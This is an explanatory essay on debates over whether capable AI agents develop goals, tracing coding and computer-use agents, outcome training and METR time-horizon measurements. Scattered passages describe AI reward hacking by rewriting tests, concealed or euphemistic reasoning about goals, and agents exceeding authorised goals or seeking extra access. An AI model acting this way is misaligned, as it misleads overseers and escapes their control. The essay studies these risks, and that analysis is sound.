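Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, defended Soares with a milder version of the claim. He thought a language model with suitable training, a suitable prompt and a scaffold like AutoGPT's already wanted things, though much less than a person does, and that later systems would want things more. He pointed out that Soares's title was about wanting, not "hidden uncontrollable wanting". He argued that people should first settle whether the ability to do long tasks comes with wants, and then debate whether anyone can see and steer those wants.

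Christiano answered that if this was all Soares meant, a better post would show language model agents achieving goals and warn that more competent ones would be frightening if they wanted something else. Kokotajlo said he had been giving people almost exactly that pitch. By this point the two disagreed mainly about what Soares had meant.

Kokotajlo and Greenblatt still differed in emphasis. Greenblatt thought readable, redirectable agents might remain possible as the technology improved. Kokotajlo also placed much of his hope in this property, but he was studying how it might fail, for example if a model learned to use euphemisms when thinking about whether its own goals had gone wrong.

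### A forecast about novels

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, wanted predictions that would separate Soares's theory from its rivals, and made one. He gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 an AI could write novels that won at least half of their comparisons with a random novel from a typical American bookstore. The judges would be either people who did not know which book was which or language models that agreed with human judges at least 70% of the time on similar tasks. If that happened, he was 85% confident that an AI about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. Together these imply about a 60% chance (0.70 × 0.85) of good AI novels without what he called "general, cross-situational goal-directedness". He expected most real-world agency to come from scaffolds that prompted for it.

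Turner also predicted that when the date came, people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works, would have a new defence of their views.

One reply was that almost the whole disagreement lay in the term "tool-like", which science was a long way from defining. Turner thought the parties could bet without a definition, by polling alignment researchers on how much a system seemed to want things and leaving unclear cases unresolved.

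There seems to be no published verdict on the forecast. Nobody had committed to holding the contest, and the parties never agreed on a test for the part about tools. A win for the AI would also have been weaker evidence against Soares than Turner implied, because Soares's argument depends on things going wrong during a task, and very little goes wrong while writing a novel, even though it takes a long time.

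Another commenter found Soares's argument plausible for carrying out plans, but less so for designing things. A strong enough network might design a rocket from a specification in one go, and people would then build a prototype, find out what they had forgotten to specify, and ask again. The usual answer is that good designers also try ideas, watch them fail and adjust, so design is full of small obstacles. The commenter thought this answer was getting weaker as language models improved.

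### Goals in plain language

Six months before Soares's post, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini (2023) had argued in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* that language model agents were good news because their desires could be redirected. They discussed systems whose beliefs, desires and plans are English sentences in a file. Their main example was Smallville, a simulated town where one resident, Sam Moore, set out to run in a local election and spent the day asking the neighbours for votes. Like Soares, they needed no claim about inner life. Their argument required only that the agents behave as if they had beliefs and desires.

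Older AI systems learned goals from numerical rewards, and this often went wrong. Researchers rewarded one system for the height of the bottom of a red Lego brick, hoping it would learn to stack the brick on a blue one. It learned to flip the red brick over. Another system, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys after it had more than it could use. A language model agent can interpret the instruction "put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos" and has learned what keys are for. People can check its goals and plans by reading the file that stores them.

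Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quantify the benefit, starting from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the chance that, if someone builds AGI, humanity loses control to it with catastrophic results. The estimate is the product of four probabilities: that safe systems are much harder to build than comparable unsafe ones, that some systems meet situations in which they seek power, that they get enough power to disempower humanity permanently, and that this is an existential catastrophe.

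$$0.4 \times 0.65 \times 0.4 \times 0.95 \approx 10\%$$

They thought language agents greatly reduced two of these factors and moderately reduced another. If "greatly" means dividing by ten and "moderately" means halving, the result is

$$0.04 \times 0.325 \times 0.04 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05\%$$

If "greatly" means halving and "moderately" means cutting by a quarter, the result is about 1.9%. So the risk falls by a factor of 200 or a factor of five, depending on what the two adverbs mean. The calculation helps show where the argument applies, but it assumes the size of the reduction. Kirk-Giannini later stressed that it concerned only loss of control, not misuse.

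The weak point is that the language model itself might have goals that are not in the file. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought the model would struggle to act on those goals. They argued that nobody tells it that its answers control an agent, and that its network does not change while the agent runs. To pursue a secret plan over many steps, it would have to leave notes in the agent's memory, where people could read them.

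The assumption that nobody tells the model about its role in the agent was already doubtful for AutoGPT, which the paper listed as a language agent. AutoGPT prompted GPT-4 for commands and addressed it as the agent, with advice on how to remember its own past actions. A commenter objected more broadly that companies would train special models to act as agents, and that these would have both the information and the incentive that the argument rules out. Kirk-Giannini replied that this was "something quite different from a language agent", and that the paper had only argued that one kind of design was safer. The commenter accepted this but expected the specially trained agents to be more useful and more profitable. If so, the safer design could be sound and still have little effect on the overall risk, since the paper's low probabilities depended on people widely adopting that design.

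The paper acknowledges that language agents might be poor at tasks that need practical know-how or experimentation, and that companies would then put more money into reinforcement learning. It recommends limiting such learning to narrow modules inside an agent that still plans in English.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were less worried that a model's reasoning in English might be misleading. Other researchers had shown that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes reasoned their way to an answer hinted at in the prompt without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini tried similar prompts on GPT-4 and did not see the effect. This gave a little reassurance about GPT-4, but it was not evidence about models that companies would later train to get results.

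### Why early failures predicted little

Seth Herd (2023), in *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, judged that AutoGPT was already an agent, though a limited one. The user gave it a goal, and it made up subgoals and pursued them, sometimes long after it should have stopped. Herd had spent about twenty years studying how the brain controls its own thinking, and AutoGPT's loops and distractions reminded him of patients with damage to the brain regions responsible for that control. He expected simple remedies to help, such as a scaffold that periodically prompted the model to check whether its recent activity seemed repetitive and kept reminding it of the long-term goal.

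Herd gave no date for this, warning only that really capable versions would take more than weeks. He allowed that larger models might overtake the approach. He thought one quick public attempt gave little reason to expect the failures to last. Another writer told him that scaffolds would hardly matter, because a new model would either be dangerous with the first crude wrapper or not be made dangerous by a slightly better one. On both views, AutoGPT's failures are weak evidence about agents in general.

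Herd also joined the discussion of Soares's post, and thought it mattered less than it seemed whether long tasks require wanting things. He said he could plan to destroy the world without wanting to carry out the plan, and perhaps an AI could too. But he expected people to add agency to language models whether or not it emerged by itself. That expectation is also a reply to *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, in which Ruthenis expected dangerous agents to need a different architecture.

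Like Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, Herd thought that agents that reasoned in English would be easier to align. A comment on Herd's *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (2023) pointed out that OpenAI can cut off an agent that runs on GPT-4, because the agent depends on OpenAI's servers. This cruder safeguard doesn't exist for an agent that runs on a downloaded model.

### Can Soares's claim be false?

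Soares called his own point "almost tautological", and for assigned goals it is. If doing a long task and wanting a result both mean reaching the result despite surprises, then every agent that reliably finishes long tasks wants to finish them, and no experiment could show otherwise.

The definition does not specify whether the prompt may vary along with the starting point. An agent that can fix a particular bug whatever state the code is in meets the definition as long as its instructions stay the same. If it is told to write documentation instead, it stops pursuing the bug, so it has no want that holds across prompts. If the prompt has to stay fixed, Soares is right almost by definition but has shown nothing alarming. The claim is alarming only if the prompt may change, and in that case it could easily be false.

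It is also unclear how strongly Soares meant this. In the title he claims only a correlation, but in the text he says that an AI that succeeded at long tasks without more wanting would be a "contradiction" or an extreme surprise. The correlation would fail if researchers compared many agents and found that those with longer time horizons kept their goals across prompts no more than the others did. But Soares named no level of ability at which wants must appear, so a defender can always say that the agents are not good enough yet.

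*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) describes simple, separate tests of abilities suspected to be necessary for long tasks, such as persistence and adaptability. Scores on one adaptability test, which borrows from developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. That fits Soares's idea that long work depends on adjusting to obstacles. But better models tend to be better at most things, which would produce a high correlation anyway. Adapting in pursuit of an assigned goal is still a skill, and doesn't show that the model wants anything. The tests don't measure whether a model keeps its goal when the prompt changes.

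In a review of Soares's post in December 2024, Steven Byrnes called the main idea correct but not new. He argued that investors who complain that AI can't run a company and people who are relieved that it has no ambitions are describing the same limitation, so overcoming it would give the second group reason to worry. Byrnes did not think this proved that disaster would follow. An AI could want both to finish a long project and to act with integrity, as people do, and integrity could win when the two conflict. Developers might also design the AI's desire to finish the project so that treachery never looked attractive, or keep people in the loop and not build such agents at all.

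Here is what each position implies about agents that later succeeded where AutoGPT had failed, and what would count against that position. Some entries spell out what the participants left implicit.

| Position | Expectation for agents that finish long tasks | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Soares | They get around obstacles, including people, and their real targets differ from the assigned ones | Agents do long, original work, take up whatever goal the prompt gives them, and stop when told |
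| Christiano | They adapt to obstacles for any goal in the prompt; lasting wants come from training on reward | Models earn high reward in many settings and develop no want for reward or anything close to it |
| Greenblatt | Their goals can stay readable and redirectable, unless reinforcement learning supplies most of their power | Hidden goals appear in agents that had little reinforcement learning |
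| Kokotajlo | They want things more strongly than AutoGPT did, perhaps visibly and controllably | Tasks get much longer, but agents return to their goals no more reliably |
| Turner | They have no general goals that carry over between situations | The same unassigned goal turns up under unrelated prompts |
| Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini | They take plain-language goals as people mean them, and their plans are readable | Agents that plan in English exploit the scoring of a task or conceal what they are doing |
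| Herd | Better memory and self-monitoring cure most loops and distraction | Loops and distraction persist after years of serious work |

Agents with a great deal of outcome training fit this table poorly. Greenblatt made no claim about them, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had a different design in mind. Soares and Christiano both expected such training to produce wants for things that had accompanied success, so finding those wants would not show which of them was right. A better experiment would give two models equally varied training on reward, one with short tasks and the other with long ones, and bring them to the same general competence. The model that can do the long tasks should show more wanting if Soares is right, while Christiano's account predicts little difference.

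## Models trained to act: coding and computer use, 2024 to early 2025

By early 2025, a language model could fix about half of the problems in a standard test set taken from real software, and OpenAI was offering subscribers an agent that operated a web browser. The scaffolds still worked much as AutoGPT's had, but programmers had built tools that suited the models better, and AI companies had begun training models on the results of the models' own actions. The new training matters for the claim that language models are not agents, because the best arguments for that claim were about models that had learned by imitation.

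### SWE-bench: real bugs and hidden tests

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 problems from 12 popular open-source Python projects. Users of these projects report bugs or request features in posts called issues. A programmer then submits changed code, often with new tests, which are short programs that run the code and check its output. Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 submissions and kept those where at least one test failed on the old code and passed on the new.

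The system receives the issue and the old code, and must write the edits without seeing the tests. A scoring program then runs the tests for that issue, along with a median of 51 others that check whether everything else still works. The system must pass all of them to get credit. The average project has about 438,000 lines of code, and the average human fix changes 33 of them, so much of the work is finding where to make the edits.

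The best model in October 2023, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. A search program pasted files that shared words with the issue into the prompt, and the model wrote its whole fix in one go, without a loop and without running any code. The search often missed every file that needed editing, but even when the researchers supplied the right files, Claude 2 resolved only 4.8%.

One of the issues came from Sphinx, a program that produces documentation. Sphinx wasn't formatting a section called "Other Parameters" properly when a particular setting was on. A model that Jimenez and colleagues had trained for such tasks edited the correct function, but made it behave as if the setting were always on. The edit failed a test with the setting off. A programmer might have found the mistake by running the code, which the model couldn't do.

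### SWE-agent: better tools for the same model

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) let GPT-4 Turbo run the code in a loop like AutoGPT's. This raised its score on SWE-bench from 1.31% to 12.47% without changing the network.

On a subset of 300 issues, GPT-4 Turbo resolved 2.7% when it had only the pasted files, 11.0% in a loop with an ordinary Linux command line, and 18.0% in a loop with tools designed for it. The loop accounted for slightly more than half of the improvement, so loops were useful, although AutoGPT's failures had shown that they were not enough.

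The tools were simple. A file viewer showed 100 lines at a time, and one command replaced a range of lines and displayed the result. If an edit broke the syntax of the code, the scaffold rejected it and explained why. It also shortened all but the last five outputs to a single line each, to save space in the context window. Yang and colleagues tested these choices by changing them one at a time:

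| Version of SWE-agent | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| Complete version | 18.0% |
| Without the syntax check | 15.0% |
| With the full record of past outputs | 15.0% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines at a time | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows whole files | 12.7% |
| Search shows one result at a time | 12.0% |
| Without the edit command | 10.3% |

A difference of three percentage points is only nine issues, so the smaller effects are uncertain. Most surprisingly, the model did better with no special search tool (15.7%) than with one that showed results one at a time, as many human text editors do. With that tool, it tended to look through every match and use up its budget.

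Mistakes still tended to lead to more mistakes. An attempt to edit a file eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but after one failed edit the chance fell to 57.2%. Part of this drop must occur because hard edits are more likely to fail the first time. Even so, Yang and colleagues attributed 23.4% of the unresolved issues to a series of failed edits.

### Devin: about one task in seven

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition announced a coding agent in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*. Devin had its own computer with a browser, a code editor and a command line. According to Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), Devin resolved 79 of 570 randomly chosen issues, or 13.86%, with up to 45 minutes for each. That is less than 1.5 percentage points above SWE-agent's score, or about one standard error for a sample of this size.

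Outsiders were less impressed once they could use Devin. Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025), in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, reported three successes, 14 failures and three inconclusive results from 20 tasks. Devin did well at copying data from the note-taking service Notion into a Google spreadsheet, and gave its user instructions on which menus to click to set up access. But it got stuck trying to collect papers from Google Scholar, and a team member spent several hours on another attempt before giving up and writing the feature themselves in about 90 minutes. In *Testing Devin* (2024), an engineer at Liquid AI describes spending $212 on ten tasks, of which one succeeded fully and one partially.

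Together, these disappointing trials produced four full successes in 30 tasks, or 13.3%, which is close to the published score. The match is partly luck, because the tasks were quite different from SWE-bench issues, but nobody should have expected an agent that failed six out of seven benchmark problems to do most of a programmer's work. Husain and colleagues' more useful complaint was that they could not predict which tasks the agent would complete.

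They also asked Devin to put several applications into a single deployment on Railway, a hosting service that does not support this. Devin spent more than a day trying different approaches and making up features that Railway did not have. This was the opposite of GPT-4's error in WebArena, where it had often given up too early. An agent that cannot recognise an impossible task will look determined whether or not it has a lasting goal, so Devin's persistence does not show that it had one, even though it resembles wanting in Soares's behaviourist sense.

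Some SWE-bench issues were nearly impossible to solve. One hidden test required an exact error message that, according to Cognition, nobody could produce without already knowing the wording. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team responded with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) explains that this set addressed vague descriptions, overly specific tests and difficult software set-ups.

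Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) reports that an October 2024 upgrade raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified from 33.4% to 49.0%, at the same price and speed. By mid-2026, gentic.news, a site that tracks AI models, listed Claude Opus 4.8 at 88.6% and Claude Fable 5 at 95.0%.

### Computer use: screenshot, click, repeat

Coding agents can do most things by typing commands, but a lot of office software expects a mouse. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet could operate such software through a scaffold that repeats four steps:

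1. The scaffold takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the user's instruction and the record so far.
2. The model returns an action, such as a click 300 pixels from the left and 540 from the top, some text to type, or a key combination.
3. The scaffold performs the action on the computer.
4. It takes a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the model reports that it has finished, reports that the task is impossible, or reaches a limit on steps.

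The model has to turn what it sees into exact coordinates, and Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* says that training it to count pixels was critical. The scaffold can also make a click miss even when the model has picked the right point. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* warns that the system shrinks oversized screenshots before the model sees them, so the model's coordinates may not match the original screen. The model also sees separate pictures rather than a video, so it can miss a notification that appears only briefly.

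Anthropic trained Claude to use a computer with only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and no internet access. The company was surprised by how quickly the skill carried over to other software, and observed Claude retrying tasks after it hit obstacles. But Claude was still easily distracted. While Anthropic's staff were recording a coding demonstration, it left the task and began looking at photos of Yellowstone National Park. Nobody had asked it to, but one detour is weak evidence that Claude had a goal of its own, since such a goal would have to recur in other runs.

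Most developers measured progress with *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2024), a set of 369 tasks on a real desktop, including work with spreadsheets, email and image editing. A script checks the final state of the computer, for example whether the agent has deleted Amazon's cookies. People completed 72.36% of the tasks.

| Date | System | OSWorld score |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best model in the original tests | 12.2% |
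| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.9%, or 22.0% with more steps |
| January 2025 | Model behind OpenAI's Operator | 38.1% |
| December 2025 | Agent S3, choosing among ten attempts | 72.6% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |

The last two scores come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces official results on a corrected version of the test. They are not strictly comparable with the earlier scores, and Operator's model scored only about 31% on the corrected version. The highest score listed in August 2026 was 90.2%, from a scaffold that could also write code.

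Researchers have since moved on to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), whose tasks are complete, long workflows across several applications. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports that there are 108 tasks and that the median one takes a person about 1.6 hours. On Steel.dev's leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 77.9% with partial credit but 41.7% when only complete success counts. Anthropic modified the tasks and grading for that run, so these scores can't be fairly compared with those of other systems, but the gap between them shows that an agent can often do most of a long task without finishing it.

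Operator was a large advance over Claude's first attempt, but it was still fragile. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) reports that its model found a suitable London concert hall in eight out of ten attempts when the prompt included hints about the website's filters, but in only three out of ten without them. OpenAI had trained the model with both imitation and reinforcement learning.

### Two training objectives

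Imitation training adjusts a network to make human text more probable:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{human text}}\left[\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})\right]$$

Here *θ* stands for the network's adjustable numbers, *x* is a document, and *x*ₜ is its token at position *t*. The network scores well if it gave a high probability to each token the human author wrote next.

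Outcome training adjusts the network to get a higher reward on average:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\right]$$

Now *τ* is a whole run by the model, including its commands and the computer's output, and *R* is the reward for the result, such as 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. The formula does not compare the model's actions with what a person would have done.

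The journalist Timothy B. Lee explains why this matters for agents in Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025). Around 2009 the computer scientist Stephane Ross trained a neural network to play a racing game by imitating his driving. Ross mostly stayed in the middle of the road, so the network had few examples of what to do near the edge. When it drifted a little, the situation was unfamiliar, so it made a worse mistake and soon drove off the track.

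Lee thinks something similar happened to AutoGPT and BabyAGI. People seldom publish text in which a program has misread its fourth error message and has to work out what to do next, so a model trained by imitation gets little practice at this. Ross fixed his network by letting it drive while he supplied the correct steering, which taught it to recover. Companies could not hire enough people to correct every mistake a language model might make, so they needed automatic feedback.

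Reinforcement learning was not new to language models. OpenAI had used it before ChatGPT's release to reward answers that human raters would probably prefer, mainly to shape the model's behaviour. Rewarding correct results at scale is easiest in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, used reinforcement learning to produce much longer chains of reasoning. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described how its R1 model had learned to go back over its earlier steps, although nobody had programmed it to. (R1 did not invent this from nothing, since its imitation training must have included people changing their minds.)

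By the end of 2025, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy was calling training on automatically checkable rewards the new major stage in building a language model (review quoted in Willison, 2025).

### One bug, eight attempts

The Sphinx issue shows how a single step of this training could work, because it has everything a training task needs: an instruction, some code and a set of tests. Developers should still keep it out of actual training because it is a benchmark problem.

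Suppose the scaffold makes eight copies of the old code and starts the same model on each. The software picks tokens partly at random, so the runs differ. In one run, the model finds the function, reads a neighbouring function that checks the setting first, and copies that check. It makes an indentation error, reads the resulting message, corrects the line and finishes. In another run, it makes the mistake from 2023 and treats the setting as always on. In a third, it edits the wrong file.

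The hidden tests pass for two of the eight runs, which get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0. The average is 0.25. A simple version of the training algorithm then changes the network in this direction:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_{i=1}^{8} (R_i - \bar{R})\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau_i)$$

The last part of the formula is the change that would make the model's actions in run *i* more probable. The two successful runs have a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so the model becomes more likely to act as it did in them. The six failures have a weight of −0.25, so the model becomes less likely to repeat those actions. Over many thousands of such tasks, training strengthens habits that tend to lead to success.

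The algorithm reinforces all the actions in the successful run, whether or not they helped, including the indentation error. Such errors will be more common in failed runs, though, so they should become rarer over time. The model also becomes more likely to read the error message and correct the line, even though no person demonstrated this. It thus gets practice at recovering from its own mistakes, which Ross's first driving network lacked.

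If all eight runs fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a model that sometimes succeeds, as Understanding AI points out. With a 2% success rate on every task, eight runs would include at least one success only 15% of the time (1 − 0.98⁸). With a 12.5% rate, roughly SWE-agent's score, that would rise to 66%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so these figures are too high, but they suggest how better tools could also have made outcome training more practical.

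### How much did the training contribute?

Lee concludes that reinforcement learning made agents possible, and the timing fits. Eric Simons, whose company makes the app-building tool Bolt.new, told an interviewer that its developers had tried to build such a product in early 2024, but the models' code was too inaccurate. A new generation of models in the middle of the year wrote code that was accurate enough.

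In a more controlled comparison, researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities trained a model on new problems, either by imitation or by reinforcement learning. On problems unlike those in training, the versions trained by imitation got worse as training continued, while those trained by reinforcement learning did almost as well as on familiar problems. This supports Lee's explanation of why agents stopped drifting so badly, but it doesn't measure how much of the improvement in commercial agents came from outcome training.

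Other things improved too. SWE-agent raised GPT-4 Turbo's score nearly tenfold without any further training, and allowing Claude more steps raised its OSWorld score from 14.9% to 22.0%. Context windows had also grown, to 128,000 tokens for GPT-4 Turbo, so an agent could keep much more of its record. Even in 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credited work on imitation training, reinforcement learning and alignment together. Outcome training was probably important, particularly for recovering from errors, but AI companies have not published enough to separate its effect from those of the other changes.

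### A goal, or a better executor?

The argument about missing incentives in janus's "Simulators" does not apply to outcome training. Outcome training also weakens janus's point that the people who wrote the training documents wanted incompatible things, because successful runs all have in common that they passed their checks.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, makes a related case against language models in an interview summarised in Web Directions' *Richard Sutton*. He argues that they have no substantive goals because they predict what a person would say and have no reward to define a right action. This fairly describes imitation training, but when a model is trained by attempting thousands of coding tasks, passing the tests clearly defines a right action.

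The change is also a problem for the detour view. In 2023 Byrnes named reinforcement learning as part of what language models lacked, and companies have now made it a major part of training them. Ruthenis can answer that this is the sort of change to worry about. But companies added reinforcement learning to existing language models, whereas Ruthenis had expected a new architecture to achieve agency first.

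None of this proves that the models have goals of their own. A skeptic can reply that outcome training only makes them better at carrying out instructions. The assigned goal changes with every training task, and a model still trying to fix Sphinx when the next prompt contained a geometry problem would get a lower reward. Training on varied tasks therefore discourages attachment to any one of them. It encourages reading the instructions, noticing errors and trying again, which are useful for whatever the user wants. These habits would be what Christiano called redirectable wants.

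Some early behaviour fits this reply. On one SWE-bench issue, Devin copied a faulty line of code from the user's description, then corrected it after the tests failed. Cognition attributed the copying to following the user too closely. That is a mistake an executor would make, though Cognition's report does not explain how the underlying models were trained. OpenAI trained Operator's model to ask for confirmation before actions such as placing an order. In a sample OSWorld task, OpenAI relied on a prompt to switch this habit off, telling the model that it had full authority and should not ask.

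The weakness of the reply is that an agent can earn reward on every task by aiming to make the check pass, as well as by aiming to follow the instructions. The two aims usually lead to the same actions, but they can lead to different ones when an agent can pass a test by rewriting it. This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that the people who set the task did not intend. Cognition restored all the test files before scoring Devin's work in case Devin had changed them. If a run that rewrites a test is rewarded, training strengthens the habit. Agents could develop a habit of seeking access and extra time in the same way, if seeking them helped on enough training tasks.

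Rewards can also teach an agent when to give up. In OSWorld, Xie and colleagues give credit for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. If developers leave such tasks out of training, giving up is never rewarded, while trying again sometimes is. An executor trained that way could keep going after its user would want it to stop, even with no goal that outlasts the task. In a 2026 test of difficult or impossible tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised goal in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none, so training models to act does not inevitably lead to such overreach.

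## How long a task an agent can finish: measurements from 2025 to November 2026

SWE-bench and OSWorld scores show that agents improved quickly, but nobody can tell from a score of 49% whether to leave an agent alone with a day's work. In March 2025 METR, which had tested GPT-4 and Claude agents in 2023, proposed a scale that is easier to interpret. It rates an agent by the length of the tasks it can finish, measured by the time a skilled person would need. METR calls this length the agent's time horizon, and its chart of time horizons became one of the best-known pictures of AI progress.

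### Timing people, then testing agents

METR's tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR first hires people to do the tasks as quickly as they can. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled professionals averaging about five years' relevant experience. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.

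This doesn't work for every task, because sometimes too few people succeed. For 29% of METR's tasks, an expert supplied the time instead, according to the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

METR then has an agent attempt each task, usually six times, and checks the runs for reward hacking. Finally it fits a logistic curve, which describes how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

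$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t$$

Here *p*(*t*) is the chance of completing a task that takes people *t* minutes. A more capable agent has a higher *α*, and *β* is how steeply its chances fall with each doubling of task length. At a 50% chance the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is

$$h = 2^{\alpha/\beta}$$

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR put its horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, also lists METR's 80% horizon for GPT-5, which was only 25 minutes. These two numbers determine the curve. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and 137 minutes is 2.45 doublings of 25 minutes, so

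$$\beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\log_2(137/25)} \approx \frac{1.386}{2.454} \approx 0.565$$

Each doubling of task length therefore cuts GPT-5's odds of success by about 43%. An eight-hour task is 1.81 doublings longer than the horizon, which gives

$$p(480) = \frac{1}{1+e^{0.565 \times 1.81}} \approx 26\%$$

An agent with a horizon of a little over two hours would still complete about a quarter of the tasks that take a person a full working day.

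### Does failure strike at a constant rate?

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simpler curve in a 2025 essay, *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*. In Ord's model an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human minutes, so its success rate has a half-life:

$$p(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

This is the same compounding-error calculation that helped explain AutoGPT's failures, but applied to minutes instead of steps. For GPT-5, it gives an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 25 minutes, and a 9% chance of finishing an eight-hour task, compared with 26%.

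The choice of curve matters somewhat to the argument about goals. If Ord's model is right, agents can get better at long tasks just by making fewer fatal mistakes per minute, so a new ability to keep pursuing a distant goal isn't needed to explain the improvement.

METR's data fit a single constant rate only roughly. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Six tosses of a fair coin all land the same way about 3% of the time, so most of GPT-5's failures were not due to chance. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AIs. In 83% of cases, an AI's repeated attempts at a task all had the same result, whereas independent attempts would have agreed about 60% of the time.

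Ord's model could still hold within each task if the failure rate differs a lot from task to task. The average success rate over such tasks falls faster at first than a single half-life predicts, and more slowly later. METR's curve differs from Ord's in the same way. So the data are consistent with the simple explanation, but they also show that task length is only part of what makes a task hard for an AI.

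### What counts as a long task

A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, not how long the agent works on it. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go where a person would revise it. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so repetition doesn't give an agent a longer horizon. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

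That is close to the kind of work Soares had in mind when he predicted that ability at long tasks would correlate with wanting things. A rising horizon is good evidence of that ability and directly answers the first of the five questions. It also counts a little towards the second, because an agent that gave up at the first obstacle would fail most such tasks.

The horizon contains no information about the other half. METR writes the goal into the instructions, starts every run afresh and scores the work that the agent hands in. An agent that drops the goal when it finishes gets the same horizon as one that would go on pursuing it under the next prompt, if they complete the same tasks. The measurement also can't reveal a goal that came from somewhere other than the instructions, unless that goal interferes with the task.

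### From an hour to a working week

METR's first paper found that the time horizons of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision METR published in January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number expected to take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The table combines its estimates with one for Claude Opus 4.6 published soon after.

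| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

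GPT-5's horizon is 55% higher here than in the original estimate, although the model is the same. With the revised horizon and the same slope, its chance of finishing an eight-hour task would be 34% instead of 26%. The revision also lowered the estimates for GPT-4. Together these changes made the trend steeper and shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The choice of tasks can therefore change the measured doubling time by about a fifth, even when the models are largely the same.

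The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had joined METR, guessed in January that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, Cotra thought this was much too low. But Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally, because METR had few very long tasks and the human times for them were often guesses. The interval spans more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at recent rates.

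METR was running out of tasks long enough to measure the newest agents. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that the tasks in the original set mostly took people eight hours or less. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to the chart in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

On 20 November 2026 METR published an update with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the news site The Information and reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

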